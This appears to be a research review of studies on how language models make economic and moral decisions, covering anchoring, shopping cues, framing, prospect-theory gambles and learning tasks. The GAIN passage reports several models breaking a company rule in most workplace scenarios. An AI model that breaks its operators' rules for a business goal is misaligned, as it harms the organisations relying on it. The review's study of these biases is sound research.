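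The reasoning models scored slightly worse on bias than similar models without reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance. Telling a model to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average.

Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no anchoring in Bini and colleagues' test, but the test question comes from a famous 1974 paper, so the models may have recognised it.

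### Is jam a treat or a staple?

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) uses shopping decisions to test whether models whose choices shift the way people's do also weigh price and quality the way people do. In September 2026, the researchers published about 140,000 questions, each offering a standard and a premium version of a product. Most questions include a cue that presents the purchase as either a treat or a routine need.

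The researchers started from a theory of how such cues affect people, by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. In this theory, a shopper values a jar of jam as follows:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

The setting changes the weights. In an organic farm shop, the shopper thinks of jam as a treat, so quality counts for more and price for less. In a convenience store jam is a staple, and the reverse holds. Suppose the standard jar costs $4 and has a quality score of 50, while the fancy jar costs $7 and scores 70. With some invented weights, the values are:

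| | Weight on quality | Weight on price | Value of standard jar | Value of fancy jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine need** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| **Treat** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 | 14 − 5.6 = 8.4 |

The fancy jar costs 15 cents more for each extra point of quality. The shopper will pay up to 10 cents per point for a staple (0.1 / 1.0) and up to 25 cents for a treat (0.2 / 0.8), so the shopper buys the standard jar as a staple and the fancy jar as a treat.

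But a shopper could make the same switch without changing either weight. If calling the purchase a treat added 2 to the fancy jar's value, that jar would win by 2 to 1. Changing the price separates the two explanations. In the routine case, a $1 price rise lowers the fancy jar's value by 1. In the treat case, it lowers the value by 0.8 if the weight on price has fallen, but still by 1 if the cue only added a bonus. Sun and colleagues therefore raised the premium product's price in steps, up to double, separately varied its quality, and measured how strongly each model's preference responded under each cue.

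They used five kinds of cue from research on consumers:

| | Treat version | Routine version |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason for shopping** | Curiosity or an upgrade | Replacing or restocking |
| **Web page** | Specialist page with staff picks | Marketplace page sorted by price |
| **Payment** | Gift card or credit | Checking account |
| **Justification** | A small reward was recently earned | No special reason |
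| **Focus** | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

All 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose the premium product more often under treat cues than under routine cues, as people do. On average, they chose it more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, a 248% increase, and the payment cue had the smallest, a 36% increase. With no cue, the models chose much as they did under treat cues, so most of the gap came from routine cues making them choose the premium product less often.

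The weights did not follow the theory. Sun and colleagues could estimate them for ten models, giving 50 model-cue pairs. The treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the pairs. If each direction were random, 25% of pairs would be expected to do so. Only one change went the right way in 62% of the pairs, and both went the wrong way in 12%.

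Random choice does not explain this result, because every model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. Doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard product's cut premium choices by 15 points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44.

The models' behaviour better fitted another part of the theory, which says that people decide what kind of purchase they face partly by recalling similar ones. When the researchers showed models eight routine purchases before a question with no cue, the models chose the premium product 49% of the time, compared with 74% after eight treats. Cues also mattered most for products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious staples.

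Larger models and models with reasoning turned on were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter version, while among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models the larger ones were less sensitive. Turning on reasoning increased the cues' effect in two of the four Qwen models. Reasoning also produced the predicted changes in sensitivity to price and quality in all four, but only with the "focus" cue, which is close to an instruction about what to prioritize.

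No people answered these questions. The predictions come from Bordalo's theory and earlier human experiments, so the 26% is how often models behave as the theory predicts people will. People given the same questions might also depart from those predictions.

Responding to these cues is not always a mistake. A shopper who describes a purchase as a treat has told a shopping assistant something about what they want, so recommending the better jam may be good service. Responding to the payment cue is harder to defend, because the buyer keeps whatever is left on the gift card and a dollar saved is worth about the same however they pay.

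### Hotel rooms and workplace rules

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choices with no agreed right answer. The models chose hotel rooms for a user from 240 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature was worth to the model. If a harbour view adds as much to a room's appeal as a discount of 300 Hong Kong dollars, the model is in effect willing to pay 300 dollars for the view.

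When choosing hotel rooms, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were generally willing to pay more than people in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. They would pay less if told that the user was a student on a budget, and more if told that the user was a business traveller whose company was paying. This adjustment is sensible, but a user who says nothing about money may get a more expensive room than they would have picked. Some smaller models tended to choose whichever room was listed first, so the researchers could not meaningfully estimate how much those models would pay.

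*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tests what models do when a workplace rule conflicts with a business goal. In one scenario, a large client will cancel its contract unless the company builds a custom feature that company policy forbids. The model can follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Each of the 200 situations also comes in five versions with an added pressure to break the rule, such as an executive's private instruction or the prospect of a bonus, for a total of 1,200 scenarios.

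Seven people judged each scenario, making 8,400 decisions in total. Their agreement was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers therefore compared how often people and models chose each action, rather than setting an answer key.

Without added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss followed it about as often as people did. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke it in 68–76% of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated the decision in 79.8% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios were in Japanese.

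People and models differed most clearly when breaking the rule would bring a personal reward. People then broke it in 20.1% of cases, almost twice as often as before. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6–4.0% of cases, and even Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke it less often than when there was no reward. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models away from self-serving behaviour. Models also have no use for a bonus, which people can at least imagine wanting.

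The benchmark's overall similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, barely reflects this difference. GPT-5 scored between 0.86 and 0.91 in the personal-reward scenarios. Few people broke the rule even in those scenarios, so a model that almost never breaks it still gets a high score.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) also asked models the same questions about dividing up goods that 150 people had answered. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than the people did, and the most advanced models were no closer to people than the others.

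### Do models prefer options written by AI?

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected 307 two-option dilemmas and added two more options to each. In an example invented for this report, an AI tutor discovers that a student has cheated and can either report it or keep quiet. One added option is a compromise, such as giving the student until Friday to own up. The other changes the problem, perhaps by having the whole class retake the test orally.

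People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and 15 models chose one of the two added options. Choosing at random among the four options would select an added one 50% of the time.

| Who chose | Added options written by people | Added options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
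| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose the added options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them, but authorship made almost no difference to people's choices. The gap was almost as large for other companies' models, so GPT-5 recognising its own work cannot fully explain it.

The gap may arise because models favour the style of AI-written text. GPT-5 had also written or reworked the original dilemmas, so options written by people may have stood out. But the two sets of added options belong to different dilemmas, and those in the GPT-5 set may have suited compromises better in ways that mattered to models but not to people. A fair test would write the added options for each dilemma twice, once by a person and once by GPT-5. If the gap remained, it would be a bias that only models show, and a practical problem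 for anyone who uses a model to choose between proposals written by people and by AI.

### Framing in high-stakes decisions

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal obligations. The benchmark goes beyond the usual rewording of gambles as gains or losses. The researchers rewrite a problem to bring out different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly. They then count how often the model's decision flips.

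The average flip rate was 28.6% in the main tests, on three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Much of this may be ordinary instability, since the models also changed many decisions after a plain paraphrase. Averaged over the three models, the rates were:

| Change | Flips after reframing | Flips after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | 41% | 20% |
| **Time horizon** | 30% | 20% |
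| **Vividness** | 13% | 15% |

Emphasising different values and changing the time horizon therefore both had clear effects. Vividness caused no more flips than paraphrasing, although more of its flips came with a large change in the model's probabilities. The flip rates come from a deliberately hard test, in which each reframing favoured the option the model had originally rejected.

Some of the rewrites may change the meaning as well as the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A human moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently. Hwang and colleagues' main comparison has no human baseline.

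General instructions and some existing ways of adjusting a model's internal activity made the models flip their choices more often. The researchers' own method, which pushes that activity towards a stable set of values, reduced flips for all three kinds of framing.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing over acting, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared models with 285 people on 22 moral dilemmas, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In dilemmas that set a rule against the greater good, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

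The researchers also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action "no" stood for. People did not show this bias. Suppose you know that a friend lied to get a job. Someone with a strong omission bias says no to "Should I tell the employer?" and yes to "Should I keep quiet?", which is consistent. A model with a bias towards "no" may say no to both, so its advice depends on how you word the question.

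PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in a later set of more realistic dilemmas, the models still showed both biases, while people showed neither. Omission bias can therefore be stronger in models than in people in one set of problems and appear only in models in another. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' moral choices.

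## How do models choose between gambles?

Some of the rewordings in the previous section may have changed what a problem meant. Gambles with stated odds largely avoid this, because each option is only a list of amounts and probabilities. Researchers can also compare choices between gambles against an exact formula, most often one from prospect theory.

### The formulas of prospect theory

Prospect theory values a gamble in two steps. A value function turns each gain or loss of *x* dollars into a subjective value:

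*v*(gain of *x*) = *x*^σ

*v*(loss of *x*) = −λ × *x*^σ

When σ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $10 counts twice as much as winning $10.

A weighting function then turns each probability *p* into a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.685 as its human benchmark, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 90% chance a weight of about 77%.

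Suppose someone offers you a coin flip that wins you $110 or loses you $100. Its expected value is 0.5 × $110 − 0.5 × $100 = +$5, so a risk-neutral chooser accepts. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated σ at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 for the median person, and Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, still treat these as the standard human values. They give

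*v*(gain of $110) = 110^0.88 = 62.6

*v*(loss of $100) = −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5

Both outcomes have the same probability, so they get the same weight, and the total is *w*(0.5) × (62.6 − 129.5). This is negative whatever the value of γ, so the median person refuses the bet. With these parameters, the prize would have to be about $251 to make the bet worth taking.

### Working backwards from choices to parameters

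Researchers infer the parameters from a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered models a series of coin flips with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss that varied in size. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, and σ is 1, then λ must lie between 6/5 and 6/4. The researchers take the midpoint, 1.35.

Most studies estimate all the parameters together. They add a rule that turns values into choice probabilities:

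P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The parameter β measures how consistently the model picks the option with the higher value. The model chooses almost at random when β is near zero, and almost always picks the higher-value option when β is very large. A computer searches for the combination of σ, λ, γ and β that best predicts the model's choices.

To measure loss aversion, a test needs gambles that set gains against losses. If every option is a loss, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies every value, so doubling λ changes the predictions exactly as doubling the choice-sensitivity parameter β would. More questions of the same kind cannot separate the two.

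### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

Ge and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison of models, people and a payoff maximiser on gambles. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
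| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. Some questions stated the odds, while others instead listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, which the researchers had drawn at random using the true odds. The models had to answer with a letter alone, a letter and a one-sentence explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Swapping the order of the options brought the total to 324 questions per model.

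The researchers then measured the correlation, across questions, between each model's choices and those of *economicus*, their imaginary payoff maximiser. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1, while the leading conversational models were all below 0.5. None of these models chose much like people. The highest correlation with the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models chose less like people than the conversational ones did.

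Conversational models also changed their choices when the options swapped places, which should make no difference. Reasoning models hardly did.

Replacing the stated odds with lists of past payoffs made every leading model less like *economicus* and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Smaller open reasoning models also shifted a lot. One plausible reason is that a model given the odds only has to multiply, while a model given a list has to count and add first. A short list also gives only a rough estimate of the odds. For example, about 12% of 20-payoff lists drawn from the 10% chance of $7 contain no wins. Consistent with this, the leading conversational models came closer to *economicus* with 100 payoffs than with 20.

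People moved the other way and chose more like *economicus* when they saw lists. This shift towards the reasoning models probably explains some of those models' increased similarity to people. The models in this study only read the lists, so the results do not cover tasks in which a model chooses, sees what it has won, and chooses again.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models towards *economicus*. Asking for a mathematical explanation was often less effective. The wording of the prompt may explain this surprising result. It asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model that answers in that order chooses before it writes any arithmetic. Ge and colleagues did not test the opposite order or collect every explanation style from people.

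### Is mathematical training the cause?

Ge and colleagues attribute the split between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning, based on comparisons between closely related versions of open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell in the conversational group, while the version that Alibaba had trained for mathematics chose far more like *economicus*. The two versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way, as did those of Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Larger models also tended to be closer both to *economicus* and to people, but a smaller reasoning model could still be closer to both than a leading conversational one.

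For Olmo 3, the researchers could also test copies saved at different stages of training. The difference between the versions was already there after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages, which use reinforcement learning and preferences between answers, had no consistent effect.

This evidence is not conclusive. The developers built the conversational Olmo 3 7B by further training an early copy of the reasoning version, so it had already received some training in reasoning, yet it still ended up in the conversational group. Reasoning models may also choose like *economicus* because they calculate the expected values first, not because training has changed their attitude to risk. A better test would have the conversational models write out the expected values before choosing.

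How much models differ from people also depends on the gambles. Ge and colleagues used only three pairs, and they say the correlation between people and *economicus* is probably low because they chose gambles that emphasise human departures from the theory. If they had included easy questions, such as $50 for certain against a 10% chance of $60, almost everyone would have agreed and all the correlations would have been higher. The study therefore shows that models differ from people on gambles where people depart most from the theory, but not how often they would differ over an ordinary range of decisions.

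### GPT-3 and its 13,000 gambles

The results for reasoning models differ greatly from those of the first well-known study of this kind. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They began with 12 classic problems from psychology. GPT-3 got six right and made common human mistakes on the other six.

GPT-3's training data probably included some of these famous problems, and small changes to them produced strange answers. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When the researchers asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

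The researchers therefore tested four versions of GPT-3 on more than 13,000 less familiar choices between gambles. They measured *regret*, the expected value that a chooser gives up by not taking the best option. Someone who takes $50 instead of a 60% chance of $100 has a regret of $10. Only the largest version did better than random choice, and it did worse than people.

Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. It was sensitive to framing, it preferred guaranteed outcomes even when they were worth slightly less, and it gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%. GPT-3 in 2022 therefore shared some human biases but chose less well than people. A reasoning model like GPT-5.1 shows almost the opposite pattern.

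### Describing the same gamble as a gain or a loss

Another 2022 study, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, measured the strength of GPT-3's framing effect by asking it to choose between a certain and a risky way of saving lives. With odds close to those in Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, GPT-3 took the risky option 11.3% of the time when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 60.0% of the time when they were described by how many would die. When the risky option had a higher chance of saving everyone, GPT-3 tended to choose it under both descriptions.

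Conversational models released years later still show the effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option under gain and loss wording, and varied how many information cards were available to them. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe choices fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

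| Model | No cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Most of the change came from the loss versions, because nearly all the models almost always chose the safe option under gain wording. Cards reduced the effect for five of the six models. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap fell to 36 points with two cards and then rose again, so more information does not reliably reduce the effect.

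The effect of loss wording can also depend on the story around the numbers. In one problem, loss wording raised Jev's probability for the risky option, but Imperatrice and colleagues found that it lowered that probability by about 11 points in an edited version. Jev still chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers.

Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models are insensitive to framing and that people are less sensitive than conversational models. But they use "framing" in a different sense, because their loss questions change winning $100 to losing $100, which changes the outcome as well as the wording. They count a chooser as consistent if it picks A among gains as often as it picks B among losses. *Economicus* is perfectly consistent by this measure, since the option with the higher expected gain becomes the one with the higher expected loss.

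Someone who answers by tossing a coin also scores as highly consistent, because they choose each option about 50% of the time under either framing. The parameters that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human choices imply that people split almost evenly on the loss questions. People's high consistency may therefore come from disagreement among them, so it is weak evidence that they resist framing better than conversational models do.

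### Do losses weigh more for models?

The gambles used by Ge and colleagues never set a gain against a loss, so they cannot measure loss aversion directly. Marks and Vollberg measured it by having nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, with gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. Prospect theory described the choices of eight models better than the alternatives did, but their loss aversion was weak, with estimates of λ from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 for people.

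Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected values, most models preferred the sure amount. These five models therefore avoided risk mainly when the expected values were equal. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble more than half the time even when it had the lower expected value.

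Even slight loss aversion can change a decision. If σ is 0.88, the coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 is worth taking only when λ is below about 1.09. A model at the bottom of the λ range would accept it, and one at the top would refuse.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, most rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at only about −26. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between options, and the ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than the amounts of money did.

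*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Qwen model was close to risk-neutral for gains and had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.54, well below the human figure of 2.25. But the human figure is disputed. Yechiam and Tarabeih compare three reviews of research on people, which put λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They estimated λ at 1.09 for GPT-4o, which makes it much less loss-averse than people according to the first review and about the same as people according to the third.

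The estimate of loss aversion, λ, was also easy to shift. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B before offering them the same bets. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the people in the experiment were loss-averse and about 0.94 when they favoured gains. GPT-4o's λ shifted in the same direction, at about 1.24 and about 1.07 respectively. It made almost no difference whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583, although a sensible reader would trust the larger one more.

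In a further test, GPT-4o read the summary of one of the three real reviews. Its λ was 1.79 after the review that reported the strongest loss aversion and 1.04 after the one that reported the weakest. The prompt told the model to use only the information provided, and that instruction may explain some of the copying. Still, the result fits with Bini and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings made models' choices less rational. A company that briefs its financial assistant on investors' biases could make the assistant more biased.

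### Why the fitted numbers are unstable

Wang and colleagues asked whether prospect theory describes models well enough for its parameters to be meaningful. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economics experiment, repeating each pair 256 times. They turned reasoning off in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so the results concern quick judgements.

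The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01, which means losses hardly count, to 4.00. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the theory failed the researchers' tests of fit. Its predictions for Llama's choice shares were off by an average of 33 percentage points. The estimates of σ varied less, from 0.43 to 0.60. These are below the human benchmark of 0.67, which implies that the models are slightly more cautious than people over gains, although the paper's text describes their risk aversion as weaker.

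The researchers then replaced the numerical odds with words. To find out what each phrase meant to each model, they first had the model choose between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with a chance described in words, such as "somewhat unlikely". They took the phrase to mean the stated probability at which the model chose each option half the time. Even when the phrases matched the numerical odds by the model's own interpretation, the estimates of λ and γ often changed considerably. The estimates for larger models were more stable, but not fully so. A measured "risk preference" may therefore depend partly on the wording of the questions.

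If a model nearly always takes the higher expected value on three pairs of gambles, many combinations of parameters predict its choices equally well, so the parameter estimates can also be unstable for this reason. Ge and colleagues estimated σ at 0.87 for GPT-5.1, which suggests caution, and 1.33 for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, which suggests a taste for risk. Yet both models chose much like *economicus* when the odds were stated. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's σ runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87.

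The human estimates have the same problem. Ge and colleagues preferred a version of the formula with separate values of β for gains and losses, which put people's σ at 0.87. The standard version fitted about equally well but put it at 0.04, which means extreme caution. The researchers advise treating the parameters as a rough summary. The raw choices are better evidence that the two kinds of model differ.

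### The St. Petersburg game

A model can also answer one gamble much as a human would, then stop resembling humans when the gamble changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, using an eighteenth-century puzzle. You flip a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second and $8 if it happens on the third, with the prize doubling for each further flip. The question is how much you would pay to play.

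The expected value is

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite. A risk-neutral chooser should pay any price, but people usually offer just a few dollars. Expected utility can explain this. For the square-root chooser from the start of this report, ignoring any other wealth, the game has an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a certain $5.83.

Huang and colleagues put the question to 28 models, the newest released in April 2026. Either 25 or 26 of the models named a finite price, with a median of $20 or $10, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers. Most still named a finite price when told to calculate the expected value first. On this evidence, the models seem about as cautious as people.

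The researchers then changed the game in four ways. For each version, they identified the bid a model would make if it reasoned only from the numbers and carried that reasoning through to the end.

| Version | Bid at the mathematical limit | Models at the limit (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| The game stops after 20 flips | $21 | 25–26 |
| The player has $10,000 and plays 100 times | $100 a game, the most the player can afford | 13–15 |
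| The player has $100, or has $10,000 | All or nearly all of the money | 13 |
| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | An infinite or otherwise extreme amount | 0 |

The 20-flip version is the most revealing. Its expected value is $21, made up of $1 from each possible flip and another $1 because a player who never gets heads still wins the top prize. It can never pay more than the unlimited game, and it pays less if the first 20 flips are all tails, so nobody should offer more for it. Yet many of the models that had offered about $10 for the unlimited game must have offered $21 for this one. They appear to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and fallen back on a reasonable-sounding number when it was not. A person who is cautious because they value extra money less would have no reason to switch methods.

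In the version with different jobs, most models avoided extreme bids, but only four to six models raised their bids steadily from a farm-produce sorter to a nurse to a computer systems manager, as the researchers expected people to do.

Telling the models to imagine being human helped a little, raising the number of human-like results from 13 to 27 out of 112 (28 models in four versions) in the runs with the least randomness. Training models to follow instructions lowered their bids more often than it made their pattern of bids human-like.

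Huang and colleagues took their idea of a human-like response from earlier research and did not give the changed games to people. One of their rules is also questionable. To count as human-like in the 20-flip version, a model must bid less than it did in the original. But the chance of reaching flip 21 is about one in a million, and the square-root chooser would value the two games at $5.83 and $5.82. A person could sensibly offer $5 for both and fail the test. The researchers also turned reasoning off in most of the models and asked only for a number, so the inconsistency might shrink if the models could compare the two games before bidding.

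### Standing in for people in four cities

These studies all asked models to choose between gambles as themselves or as an unspecified human. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer as particular people. They used earlier surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing and 101 in Dhaka, where the respondents were mainly taxi drivers. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, were given each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and predicted their choices in nine or ten lotteries.

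The researchers summarised the choices with a single number, *r*, from the utility function

*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

An *r* of 0 means risk neutrality, 0.5 gives the square-root chooser, and higher values mean more caution.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
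| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o portrayed people as too cautious in every city. In one of the Sydney lotteries, respondents could choose an even chance of $20 or $0.50. This gamble is worth about as much as a certain $7.33 with the human *r* for Sydney, about $1.72 with GPT-4o's, and about $5.60 with o1-mini's. GPT-4o was this cautious even though the prompt told it to compare the options' expected values.

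The reasoning model was closer to people everywhere, though only barely in Dhaka. Reasoning models are less human-like on the gambles of Ge and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible. People in these surveys were only moderately cautious on average, so a model that moves towards risk neutrality also moves towards them. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong.

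For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, expecting the language to suit the respondents better, but the predictions got worse. GPT-4o's *r* for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, when the true figure was 0.130. Translating the prompt therefore changed the simulated residents' attitude to risk by more than the difference between the real residents of Nanjing and Sydney. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle Chinese better, but a researcher who simulates a population in only one language could not notice an error like this.

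## How do models decide when they must learn from wins and losses?

Real decisions rarely come with stated odds or a list of past outcomes like those Ge and colleagues showed their models. People often learn what an option is worth only by choosing it. Unlike a single question, a task with feedback therefore tests how a chooser balances trying options to learn about them (exploration) against using the best option so far (exploitation).

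The simplest test of learning from wins and losses is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and sees what it pays. Suppose button A pays $1 with a probability of 75% and button B pays $1 with a probability of 25%. If you try each once, about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) A pays nothing and B pays $1. If you then press only B, you lose an average of 50 cents a round compared with pressing A, or $49 over the next 98 rounds. Trying each button ten times first would cost an average of only $5 and would nearly always reveal the better one.

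Researchers usually score bandit tasks by cumulative regret, which *DORA Explorer* (2026) defines as follows:

regret = (number of rounds × average payoff of the best option) − sum of the average payoffs of the options chosen

### Four decks of cards

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models and 360 people on three classic psychological tasks. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The people had an average age of 19, and 120 of them did each task.

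In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws 80 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a penalty. The player doesn't know how the decks differ. With some invented amounts, they might look like this:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalty | Chance of penalty | Average result per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $25 | 50% | −$2.50 |
| B | $10 | $125 | 10% | −$2.50 |
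| C | $5 | $5 | 50% | +$2.50 |
| D | $5 | $25 | 10% | +$2.50 |

Decks A and B are tempting because they pay more per card. Deck B is especially misleading because about 35% of players who drew ten cards from it would get no penalty.

All five models drew from the good decks more often than people did and learned faster. Claude had the highest median score. Every model except GPT-4o came close to two standard computer strategies for bandit tasks. One, *upper confidence bound*, adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. The other, *ε-greedy*, usually picks the best option so far but occasionally picks at random.

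In the last ten rounds, people split their choices about evenly between decks C and D, which are equally good. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, where penalties are rare, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C, where penalties are frequent but small. The score does not reflect this difference because it is based only on how often a player chose a good deck.

### Bets on visible odds

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player can see the odds and doesn't have to learn them. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and one of the ten hides a coin. They guess the colour of that box and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their current score on it. A correct guess wins the amount of the bet and a wrong guess loses it. Over 64 rounds, the split between the colours varies from 6:4 to 9:1.

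The models nearly always chose the more common colour. People did so less reliably, especially at 6:4, but they adjusted their bets to the odds far more than the models did. People bet about 25% of their score at 6:4 and much more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, Claude bet over 60%, GPT-4o generally bet under 50%, and Gemini typically bet under 30%, though it raised its bets noticeably when the odds were best.

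Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored people, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini scored lower. All five models chose colours almost equally well, so their scores differed mainly because they bet different amounts.

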